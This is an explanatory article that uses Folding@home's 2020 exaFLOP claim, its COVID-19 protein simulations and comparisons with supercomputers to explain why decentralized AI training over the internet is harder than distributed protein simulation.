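# Folding@home's 2020 exaFLOP and what it implies for decentralized AI training

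## How Folding@home works and how it grew in early 2020

On 25 March 2020 Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, announced on Twitter that it had "crossed the exaFLOP barrier", meaning more than a billion billion operations per second. A few days earlier the total had been 470 petaFLOPS, less than half as much, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Storms Into ExaFLOP Territory As PC Warriors Battle COVID-19*. In between, hundreds of thousands of people had been installing the project's software to help study SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Whether this means home computers could also train AI models together depends a good deal on how Folding@home divides its work, because its scientists worked hard to find a form of their problem that divides well.

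A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. The total work in a long calculation is also measured in FLOPs. FLOPS, with a final S, is a rate, floating-point operations per second. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and one exaFLOPS is 10^18, so the "exaFLOP" in the announcement was strictly an exaFLOPS. Two kinds of chip supplied this computing power. The central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor, with a few cores that can each run any sort of program. The graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to update every pixel on a screen, but they can update every atom in a simulated protein just as well.

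The chemist Vijay Pande launched Folding@home at Stanford University on 1 October 2000. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, recall that one inspiration was the music-sharing service Napster, because if strangers could pool song files, they might pool processors too. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports more than 40,000 participants and 10,000 CPU-years in roughly the first year. Sony put the software on the PlayStation 3 in 2007, which took the project past one petaFLOPS, but interest then slowly faded. Greg Bowman, Pande's former doctoral student, became director in 2018 and ran the project from Washington University in St. Louis during the pandemic. According to Gardner (2023), in *Folding@home*, Bowman moved it to the University of Pennsylvania in the summer of 2022 and still leads it there.

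### From one long simulation to many short ones

The software performs molecular dynamics. It represents a protein and the surrounding water as atoms, each with a position and a velocity. At every step it calculates the force on each atom from the others, using a table of physical parameters called a force field, and then moves all the atoms a tiny distance. A step covers a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), and each step starts from the result of the one before. Proteins take microseconds to seconds to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps. In the project's early days, a CPU simulated about one nanosecond of motion per day. At that speed, a microsecond would take nearly three years and a millisecond about 2,700 years.

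Adding computers does not help much with a chain of steps like that. Pande's group got around this by using the fact that a protein spends little of its folding time actually changing state. In the simplest case, it has two states, unfolded and folded, with an energy barrier between them. It fluctuates on one side until a chance combination of movements carries it over, and the crossing itself is quick.

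If the chance of crossing per unit of time is a constant, *k*, a simulation of length *t* crosses with probability 1 − e^(−*kt*), which is close to *kt* when *t* is short. Out of *M* separate simulations, about *Mkt* will cross. For example, if a protein takes ten microseconds to fold on average, ten thousand simulations of ten nanoseconds each add up to 100 microseconds, and around ten of them should catch the protein folding, even though each lasts only a thousandth of the average folding time. Dividing the number of crossings by the total simulated time gives an estimate of the folding rate.

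Shirts and Pande worked out a limit of this method in 2001. If the protein has to cross two barriers in sequence, each short simulation must cross both on its own, and *M* simulations no longer give an *M*-fold speed-up. The shortfall is small when one barrier is much higher than the other and grows as their heights become more similar. Shirts and Pande also showed that the full speed-up returns if all the other simulations restart from the place one has reached whenever it crosses a barrier. But then the simulations are no longer independent, and the computers running them have to communicate.

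### Work units and the map that joins them

Folding@home splits its simulations into work units. A volunteer's computer downloads a work unit from a server, runs it and sends back the result. This takes from tens of minutes to a few days, depending on the hardware and the protein, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). During the run, the computer exchanges no data with the server or with other volunteers' computers.

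Not all the pieces are independent, however. Folding@home's explainer, *Protein Folding*, describes four levels. A project is one protein under study. Each run starts from a particular shape of that protein, and the run's clones all start from that shape but with different atomic velocities, so their motions diverge. A clone is usually too long for one machine, so the servers split it into generations, and each volunteer continues from where the last one stopped. Runs and clones can be computed in parallel, but the generations of a clone must be computed in order. Work units have deadlines because a slow machine delays the later generations of its clone, though it doesn't delay other clones.

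Once the results are back, researchers need to combine them into a single account of the protein. The early two-state picture soon proved inadequate because even small proteins turned out to have intermediate states that could last longer than a whole simulation. From 2004, Pande's group published work on a more general tool, the Markov state model, which describes the states in which a protein tends to stay and the probabilities of moving between them.

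To build one, a program first sorts all the simulated snapshots into *n* states by similarity of shape. It then counts how often the simulations went from state *i* to state *j* within a fixed interval, the lag time. Zimmerman and colleagues add 1/*n* to every count, so that no hop has a probability of exactly zero, and divide by the total for state *i*:

*T_ij* = (*C_ij* + 1/*n*) / Σ_k (*C_ik* + 1/*n*)

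Here *C_ij* is the count and *T_ij* the estimated probability of the hop. The long-run share of time the protein spends in each state is the list of numbers π that satisfies π*T* = π, meaning that another round of hopping leaves the list unchanged.

No single simulation has to cover the whole path. If one goes from state A to state B and another goes from B to C, the model contains a route from A to C. This assumes that the protein's next transition depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. How well that assumption holds depends on the states and the lag time. In *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020), Bowman compares the approach to people all over the world driving around their own neighbourhoods and sending in their GPS coordinates.

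In 2010, the method succeeded with NTL9, a protein of 39 amino acids that takes about a millisecond to fold. The protein folded completely in only a few of the simulations, but the model built from all of them contained many folding routes and gave a folding time close to the laboratory measurement.

### The rush of March 2020

John Chodera's laboratory sent out the first simulations of SARS-CoV-2 proteins in February 2020. On 10 March, Folding@home (2020) announced that a first wave of coronavirus projects had gone into full production. Three days later, the chipmaker NVIDIA asked gamers to lend their GPUs. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months.

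For a while, there was not enough work for the volunteers' computers. Volunteers complained on the project's forum of GPUs sitting idle for two days. In *COVID-19 - new WUs available?*, site administrator Joe_H (2020) explained that requests for work were arriving at more than ten times the rate of a week earlier. Staff had brought old servers back into use and finished setting up some recently bought ones, and they were preparing others on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Getting a work unit still took luck, even though the servers were sending out over 50,000 an hour.

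Receiving results caused as much trouble as sending out work. In IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19*, Bowman told the journalist Andy Patrizio that a three- to five-fold rise in traffic was no problem, but at twenty-fold the servers were "struggling to write all the info people were finding to disk". The project had six servers, at Washington University and partner sites, and at one point it stopped sending out work units altogether. It also ran out of simulations to send, because scientists have to prepare each new project by hand, which a million new volunteers do not speed up.

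Technology companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provided cloud capacity and other help, and the university's IT staff helped manage the servers. With this help, results that used to take weeks or months were coming back in days by the end of March, according to Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@home* (2020), and researchers could use them to decide where to look next.

### The Spike protein

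The best-known result of that spring concerns Spike, a protein on the surface of the virus. Spike consists of three interlocking chains, and the simulated system, including the surrounding water, contained about 443,000 atoms. To infect a cell, Spike has to open and expose a receptor-binding domain, the part that attaches to a human protein called ACE2. Most of the time Spike stays closed, which hides the domain from antibodies. It opens so rarely that an ordinary simulation will probably miss it. Voelz and colleagues note that conventional simulations of similar total length, on supercomputers and on the special-purpose machine Anton 2, showed only small fluctuations around the starting shape.

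Zimmerman and colleagues therefore began with a search. Their algorithm, FAST, runs a batch of simulations, builds a Markov state model from them, and ranks the states by how promising each looks as a new starting point. The ranking favours shapes that are already more open, but leaves some room for general exploration. The next batch then starts from the top of the list. For SARS-CoV-2 they ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations, each 40 nanoseconds long:

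22 × 22 × 40 ns = 19,360 ns = 19.36 microseconds

This part ran on Azure, not on volunteers' computers. The 22 simulations within a round are independent, but a new round cannot begin until the previous round's results have been returned and ranked. On home machines, where a work unit may take days and the owner may switch the computer off, 22 such waits in a row would have been slow. Voelz and colleagues put the cost of the cloud runs at about $70,000 and estimate that capturing the same motion by conventional simulation would have cost well over $3 million.

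The volunteers then ran 1.1 milliseconds of simulation, almost 60 times as much as the search, starting from a varied set of the structures it had found. None of these runs had to wait for a new ranking. The volunteers' data made it possible to estimate how often Spike adopts the open shapes that the search had found.

In the finished model, with 3,000 states, Spike opens one domain at a time and often much further than laboratory images of unbound Spike had shown. This opening exposes a patch that appeared buried in those images, whether the protein was closed or open, which explains how an antibody called CR3022 can bind there. In simulations of three coronaviruses, the Spike of SARS-CoV-1, which caused the 2003 outbreak, was open enough to bind ACE2 most often, that of SARS-CoV-2 less often, and that of a milder virus, HCoV-NL63, never. The team proposed a trade-off between hiding from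 antibodies and getting into cells, though three viruses are limited evidence for it.

The other proteins went through the same two stages, with a shorter search. Altogether the volunteers produced 0.1 seconds of simulated time, whereas a typical modern dataset covers a few microseconds of one protein. The 0.1 seconds is the total across 36 datasets, each made up of many short runs, and the largest dataset holds about 11 milliseconds. The simulations revealed over 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that are absent from a protein's laboratory structure but open as the protein moves. A drug might bind in these pockets.

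The COVID Moonshot, an international effort to design a patent-free antiviral, used the data and also had volunteers' computers run calculations for it. Its target was the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, and Folding@home estimated how tightly candidate molecules would bind to it. These calculations take so much computing that researchers usually manage a few dozen at a time. Because each molecule is a separate job, the network was able to get through tens of thousands, which helped chemists choose what to make and test.

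### What came of the results by 2026

The wide opening of Spike now has laboratory support. In June 2025, Folding@home's *Experimental confirmation of spike dynamics* reported that a team at Generate Biomedicines had designed an antibody against one of the hidden surfaces and imaged it attached to Spike by cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules with electrons. The structures show Spike opened up to let the antibody in, but they don't show how often Spike opens by itself. The team included Max Zimmerman, first author of the 2021 paper, so the confirmation was not fully independent. As for treatment, Generate Biomedicines' *Generative AI Unlocks Powerful Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2 and Future Viral Threats* describes two Spike antibodies, and the company has deprioritized both for internal development.

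Most of the pockets are still predictions. One is in Nsp16, an enzyme that helps the virus evade the immune system. Known coronaviruses share this pocket and the related human proteins lack it, so a drug aimed there might work against many coronaviruses with few side effects. But among the coronavirus findings, Folding@home's *Project Timeline* lists experimental confirmation only for Spike. There is some reason for optimism, because Bowman's group had earlier predicted a pocket in an Ebola protein and then confirmed it by chemical labelling, but each new pocket still needs its own experiment.

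The Moonshot has produced a drug candidate on its second attempt. Its leaders expected to be ready for a first human trial of their lead compound, DNDI-6510, in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *The power of open innovation for drug discovery*. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that was helping to develop the compound, wrote that it "ultimately failed in early testing". In September 2025 DNDi (2025) nominated a backup, ASAP-0017445, as a pre-clinical candidate, the stage before human trials. The backup blocks the main protease of several coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. A partner consortium, ASAP, led the later optimization of the molecule, so the volunteers' calculations were one early contribution among several.

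## How the exaFLOP figure was calculated and how it compares with supercomputers

Folding@home estimated the exaFLOP figure by counting the devices that had recently sent back work and multiplying the number of each kind by an assumed speed. Zimmerman and colleagues explain that measuring the speed directly would have been difficult because the hardware varied so much, the project protected its volunteers' anonymity, and people switched their machines on and off as they liked. Depending on the assumptions, estimates of the network's speed in the spring of 2020 range from about 0.5 to nearly 2.5 exaFLOPS.

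### What counts as one operation

An addition or a multiplication is one FLOP on any chip. Exponentials and square roots are less clear-cut. GPUs compute them very efficiently, while an ordinary PC processor, which belongs to a family called x86, needs a series of simpler steps. Folding@home therefore publishes two totals. In its native count, an exponential on a GPU is one operation. In its x86-equivalent count, the same exponential is worth the 20 operations that an x86 processor would need. A page of questions and answers, Folding@home's *FLOPS*, gives the conversions:

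| Function | Native FLOPs | x86-equivalent FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 | 15 |
| Reciprocal square root | 2 | 16 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 20 |
| Exponential | 1 | 20 |

The x86-equivalent total for GPUs is still only about twice the native one, because most of the code is simple arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of the native operations are exponentials and the rest are simple, the x86-equivalent count is (1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 1 + 19*p*, times the native count. For an average GPU, the project assumes 1.672 native or 3.53 x86-equivalent TFLOPS (one TFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second). The ratio of 2.11 corresponds to about one exponential in every 17 operations.

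The blog post that introduced the second count, also titled *FLOPS*, explained that the native count had been deliberately conservative and that the new one would be easier to compare with other computers' figures. That makes sense for computers that run on x86 processors, but the native count is the closer match for Summit, the supercomputer everyone compared Folding@home with in 2020. Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was then the fastest on record. It got 95% of its computing power from GPUs, according to Techgage. Its official figures count the additions and multiplications those GPUs perform, with no extra credit for being good at exponentials.

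### The website's total

Folding@home's announcement that it had "crossed the exaFLOP barrier" used the x86-equivalent count. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduced the statistics page from the project's website as it stood late on 25 March. The page listed 435,563 GPUs and 4,630,510 CPU cores, with a total of 0.77 native exaFLOPS and 1.55 x86-equivalent exaFLOPS. The native count was therefore still below one exaFLOPS on the day of the announcement.

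The page's figures also give a rough idea of the speeds the project assumed. Apple computers contributed no GPUs, and their row shows 230,198 cores supplying 2,578 TFLOPS, or 0.0112 TFLOPS per core. At that speed, all the CPU cores on the page would supply about 52 petaFLOPS, leaving 716 petaFLOPS of the native total to the GPUs, an average of 1.64 TFLOPS each. Because GPUs account for 93% of the native total, any error in their assumed speed would change the result by nearly the same percentage.

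The leap from 470 petaFLOPS a few days earlier was also smaller than it looked. In *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer had copied the totals from the statistics page: 473,938 native TFLOPS and 958,011 x86-equivalent TFLOPS. So the 470 petaFLOPS was a native figure, while the exaFLOP was an x86-equivalent one. On either count, the network grew by about 62% in those few days, whereas the headlines implied that it had more than doubled. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* mixed the counts the other way round, comparing an x86-equivalent 98.7 petaFLOPS from the beginning of March with the native 470, which made a tenfold rise look less than fivefold.

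On 13 April the project tweeted that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). Users in another forum thread, *Over 2 exaflops!*, gave the figure as 2.43 and pointed out that this was the x86-equivalent count and that the native count was somewhere over one exaFLOPS. If the ratio between the two counts was the same as in March, the native figure was about 1.2 exaFLOPS.

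But both counts used a 50-day window, so a volunteer who returned one work unit in early March and then uninstalled the software still counted as active in mid-April. The project could also count the same machine more than once. In *Over 2 exaflops!*, a user named Darth_Peter_dualxeon described running the software on one PC and restarting it by hand. Their personal statistics page showed 13 active clients for the past 50 days and three for the past seven. It is unclear whether the FLOPS total contained duplicates on that scale, since most people probably had less trouble with the installation. In *Statistics (not the usual...)*, another user noted that some very large resources had joined in March and left soon afterwards.

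A site administrator replied in that thread that the project calculated its total from the work units people had completed. If so, the figure would measure work done. However, Zimmerman and colleagues say the website based its estimate on a fixed speed per device. Their account is the better evidence because they published the speeds.

### The paper's total

For their 2021 paper, Zimmerman and colleagues used the same method with a window of three days. At the network's peak, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores took part within such a window. With the speeds they assumed, the sum is:

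280,000 GPUs × 3.53 TFLOPS = 988,400 TFLOPS

4,800,000 cores × 0.0127 TFLOPS = 60,960 TFLOPS

Total: 1,049,360 TFLOPS, or about 1.05 exaFLOPS

The reported result is 1.01 x86-equivalent exaFLOPS, so the exact device counts were presumably a little lower than the rounded ones. At the native speed of 1.672 TFLOPS per GPU, the same devices supply 0.53 exaFLOPS.

The speeds are almost the same as those behind the website's March total, so the difference between 1.01 and 2.43 exaFLOPS must come mostly from the shorter window. If the website was still using similar speeds in April, more than half of the capacity it listed then came from machines that had not taken part in the previous three days, or from counting the same machines more than once.

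Zimmerman and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative because they assume the average device is slower than hardware from before 2015. NVIDIA's GTX 980, a 2014 graphics card, can reach 5 native TFLOPS, three times the speed they assume for graphics cards. Intel's Core i7 4770K, a 2013 processor, can reach 0.046 TFLOPS per core, 3.6 times the speed they assume for processor cores. If every graphics card and processor core had matched these speeds, the network would have had a native capacity of about 1.6 exaFLOPS.

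On the other hand, the method treats every device that took part in the three days as if it had been running the whole time. Many home computers run for only part of the day, and in the spring of 2020 many of them were waiting for work. The two errors have opposite effects on the estimate. Assuming the devices were as fast as the GTX 980 and the i7, the native estimate of 0.53 exaFLOPS would be right if they were computing for a third of the time. That seems plausible for a population of gamers and enthusiasts, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude, but there is no good reason to trust its second digit.

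### Five, ten or fifteen times Summit

A supercomputer's official speed is its score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark used by the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines every June and November. HPL generates a large system of *n* equations in *n* unknowns and solves it by elimination. This takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the machine's score is that number divided by the running time. Solving ten million equations requires about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which would take Summit about 75 minutes.

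Summit's HPL score was 148.6 petaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *November 2019* (2019). Its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every chip did useful arithmetic in every cycle, was about 200 petaFLOPS, according to Papatheodore's *Summit Architecture Overview* (2019). Comparisons with Folding@home gave different multiples because they used different totals for Folding@home and different measures of Summit's speed. Zimmerman and colleagues divided their 1.01 exaFLOPS by Summit's peak and got five. The tweet of 25 March gave a multiple of about ten, which matches the website's 1.55 exaFLOPS divided by the HPL score. PC Gamer's *Folding@Home is now equivalent to an exascale supercomputer* (2020) gave both, with "more than 5x" in the article and "~10x" in the tweet below it. The "15 times" of April, which Thubron repeated in *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top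 500 supercomputers combined*, matches neither measure exactly, since 2.4 exaFLOPS is 16 times the HPL score and 12 times the peak.

All these multiples compare different kinds of arithmetic. HPL requires double precision, in which each number uses 64 bits and has about 16 significant digits. Folding@home uses single precision, with 32 bits and about seven digits. According to the page for its benchmark program, FAHBench, single precision is enough for useful molecular dynamics. This helps the project because consumer GPUs are very slow at double precision. Folding@home suggests that manufacturers limit them this way so that researchers will buy more expensive cards.

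Summit's GPUs can do about twice as many single-precision operations per second as double-precision ones, so the machine's single-precision peak is about 400 petaFLOPS. The table shows how much the choice of precision affects the comparison.

| Folding@home total | exaFLOPS | Multiple of Summit's HPL score | Multiple of its double-precision peak | Multiple of its single-precision peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
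| Website, mid-April, x86-equivalent | 2.43 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Website, 25 March, x86-equivalent | 1.55 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Website, 25 March, native | 0.77 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Paper, three days, x86-equivalent | 1.01 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Paper's devices, three days, native | 0.53 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The most comparable figures, in the bottom right-hand corner, use native operations, a short window and the same precision. On that basis Folding@home had about 1.3 times Summit's capacity. This slightly understates Folding@home's advantage, because no real program reaches a machine's theoretical peak, and Summit would have fallen well short of 400 petaFLOPS on protein simulations. Folding@home was therefore probably faster than Summit at protein simulations, but by much less than a factor of ten.

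By the time the paper came out in May 2021, Summit was no longer the fastest supercomputer. Japan's Fugaku had overtaken it in June 2020 and reached 442 petaFLOPS on HPL by that November, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2020). The paper's 1.01 exaFLOPS is 2.3 times that score.

### One connected problem or many separate ones

The equations in HPL form a single problem. At each stage of the elimination, some processors finish a strip of the table and have to pass it to others before the work can continue. Summit has a dedicated high-speed network for this traffic. Folding@home's volunteers had home internet connections, and their machines exchanged no data with each other while working.

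A rough calculation shows how slowly Folding@home's machines would have run HPL. To solve *n* equations, *P* machines are usually arranged in a square grid, and each has to receive about *n*²/√*P* numbers during the run. For ten million equations and 280,000 machines, that is about 190 billion numbers per machine, or 1.5 terabytes in double precision, which would take about 33 hours to receive at 100 megabits per second. The arithmetic would take only around 20 minutes at 0.53 exaFLOPS, generously assuming that home GPUs could match their single-precision speed in double precision. In practice, the machines would also lose time waiting for each other at every stage, and one volunteer switching off a PC could hold up everyone else.

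Summit could have run protein simulations as separate jobs, one on each of its 27,648 GPUs, so a supercomputer can do both its own kind of work and Folding@home's. In its tweet of 13 April, the project was fairly careful to describe Folding@home as a complement to machines like Summit, which use thousands of GPUs at once for short calculations.

The same tweet claimed that Folding@home was faster than the top 500 supercomputers combined. In November 2019, the HPL scores of all 500 machines added up to 1.65 exaFLOPS. The website's 2.43 exaFLOPS is well above that total, but the native equivalent of about 1.2 and the paper's 1.01 are both below it. The claim therefore holds only with both the x86-equivalent count and the 50-day window. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that Folding@home exceeded the top 100.

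### The first exascale computer

Zimmerman and colleagues also call Folding@home the first exascale computer, but Oak Ridge had made a similar claim for Summit almost two years earlier. In June 2018, a genome-comparison program reached 1.88 exaops (billion billion operations per second) on Summit. *Genomics Code Exceeds Exaops on Summit Supercomputer* (Hines, 2018) said the program "broke the exascale barrier". By November it had reached 2.36 exaops, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) called it the first code in the world to pass that mark.

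The program did this with mixed precision, doing part of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Summit's GPUs have circuits for such work called tensor cores, which NVIDIA designed for deep learning and which give the machine a peak of 3.3 exaops. In 2019, a deep learning program that searches for good neural network designs sustained 1.301 exaFLOPS on 27,510 of Summit's GPUs. That was about 38% of the machine's 16-bit maximum, according to *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019).

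HPL-AI is a version of HPL that allows lower precision. Buck's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record* reported that Summit reached 445 petaFLOPS on it in 2019, three times its ordinary HPL score. Fugaku reached 2 exaFLOPS in 2020, and TOP500 called its results the first measurements above one exaFLOPS "for any precision on any type of hardware". That claim seems to conflict with Summit's earlier runs above one exaFLOPS, unless only standard benchmarks count as measurements. It also leaves out Folding@home, which had an estimate but no benchmark score.

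Summit was the first system to reach one exaFLOPS, in 2018, if operations at any precision count. In supercomputing, exascale usually means 10^18 double-precision operations per second on HPL. Frontier, another Oak Ridge machine, was the first to meet that standard, scoring 1.102 exaFLOPS in June 2022. Folding@home's strongest claim to being first is in single precision, where it was probably ahead of any one supercomputer in the spring of 2020. Even in single precision, its native total passed one exaFLOPS only with the 50-day window.

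Five machines now exceed one exaFLOPS on HPL. LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, entered the list at number one in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOPS and kept its place in November, when the top ten did not change, according to TOP500 (2026). El Capitan follows at 1.809, then Frontier at 1.353, Aurora at 1.012 and Germany's JUPITER Booster at almost exactly one, as Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* reported. HPL scores represent such machines at their best. LineShine also came first in November on HPCG, another benchmark that depends much more on how fast a machine can move data, but with 22 petaFLOPS, or 1% of its HPL score.

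## Why training an AI model over the internet is harder than simulating proteins

Each Folding@home volunteer could finish a work unit without waiting for anyone else. Computers that train an AI model together normally have to combine their results after every step, which takes seconds or less in a data center. If the computers are in many places, have different owners and are connected by the ordinary internet, as in decentralized training, those exchanges have to become much smaller or much rarer. Developers have found several good ways to do this, and in March 2026 one group presented a finished model with 72 billion parameters, though each contributor needed at least eight data-center GPUs.

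### One step of training

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training step, a computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions (the loss) and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The list of these corrections, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is as big as the model.

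In data parallelism, each of *R* computers holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The computers then average their gradients and all make the same update:

θ_new = θ_old − η (*g*_1 + *g*_2 + … + *g_R*) / *R*

Here θ is the full list of parameters, *g_i* is the gradient from computer *i* (a set of corrections to θ_old), and η sets the size of the step. To calculate its next gradient, a computer needs θ_new, which it can't get without the gradients from all the others. If it continued with only its own, its copy of the model would drift away from the rest, and its corrections would soon no longer suit theirs. Folding@home replaced a long chain of steps with many short runs, but training can't, because a thousand briefly trained models aren't equivalent to one that has trained for a long time.

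Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a calculation for home connections, assuming an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. For each update, a computer has to send its gradient and receive the combined one, with 32 bits per number:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

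DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. Each update would need an 8-day exchange, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Most homes download faster than they upload, which could at best halve the figure. If each exchange had to finish in ten minutes on the same connection, volunteers could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters this way.

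### Exchanging less, and less often

The most effective remedy is to exchange updates rarely. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, in which each computer trains its own copy of the model for many "inner steps" without contacting the others. In the "outer step", each computer subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the computers average these differences to update the shared model, from which they all start again. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo works with up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. That would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

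Training becomes less efficient as more nodes (computers or clusters with their own copies of the model) take part, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of the progress. Going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a single cluster to reach the same quality. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it extrapolates to 10,000 nodes from only eight. Folding@home's simulations have no comparable penalty because they run independently.

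Developers can also reduce the data sent in each exchange. Quantization stores the numbers in fewer bits, and going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter. Sparsification sends only some of the changes, usually the largest. Both make the update less accurate. To limit the error, each computer saves what it left out and adds it to a later update, but this takes up memory.

SparseLoCo, the method used for the 72-billion-parameter model, combines all three ideas. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, each participant takes 30 inner steps, divides most of its changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the 64 largest in each block. It sends each of these as a 2-bit number, with 12 more bits to record its position:

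Full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The compressed block is 146 times smaller, and participants exchange updates only once every 30 steps, so each uploads about 4,400 times less than it would if it sent full gradients at every step.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of exchanging updates, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These figures are not quite consistent. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if each of a participant's eight GPUs had that much bandwidth, or if the limits were really in megabytes per second. If a participant's whole connection were limited to 500 megabits per second, its machines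 would spend about a third of the time waiting.

### Splitting the model

All these methods still require every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion parameters fill 144 gigabytes, and training needs several times more for gradients and other running totals. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. The 72-billion-parameter run required NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting a machine with eight of them costs about $50 an hour, and objects that almost nobody can join on those terms. The objection is fair, although Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is building a rival system.

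The alternative is to split the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so each machine can hold a few consecutive layers, known as a stage. It sends its intermediate results to the next stage, and the corrections later travel back the same way. Ryabinin and colleagues showed in 2023, with a system called SWARM, that larger models split this way spend proportionally less time communicating, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them.

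The data is still too much for a home connection unless developers compress it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the company Pluralis Research used to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. At each boundary between stages, that model produces 5,120 numbers per token, which comes to 671 megabits for a passage of 4,096 tokens. Sending this at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds, whereas a contributor's GPU typically finished its computation in less than 0.3 seconds.

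Pluralis solved this with a technique it calls Protocol Models. It builds the layers so that their outputs can vary in only about 51 directions, which means a machine needs to send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. The receiver can reconstruct the full output exactly, but the restriction leaves the model less freedom to learn. Without it, the same design would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion.

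Splitting the model also makes the machines depend on each other more. Every passage has to go through all seven stages and back, and the slowest stage limits the speed of the rest. Several machines hold copies of each stage. To keep these copies similar, the machines average 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

### Reinforcement learning

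So far this section has discussed pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that the machines writing the attempts can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, which leaves time to send out new copies in the background. These machines return text, which is tiny compared with a gradient, and they don't need to communicate with each other while writing. Of all the training methods, this is the most similar to Folding@home's system of work units.

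Prime Intellect used it in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as the machines updating the model. Some of that work was wasted, because the system discarded groups of attempts that all scored the same, since the model couldn't learn from them. Memory is also a problem, because 32 billion parameters fill 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The method also requires a model that has already been pretrained. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized setting for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

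### What people have trained

Volunteers trained a model on consumer hardware as early as 2021. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), their run took 22 days and would have taken a standard eight-GPU server over three months. Later runs have been much larger. The table uses the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose figure comes from the company's own measurements.

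| Pretraining run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | Machines at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, with 112 H100 GPUs |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants, each with a full copy of the model |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20, each with at least eight B200 GPUs |
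| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented A100 GPUs |

INTELLECT-1, also by Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way, and INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven benchmarks. But most of the gaps were small, and Meta had used about 40% more computation.

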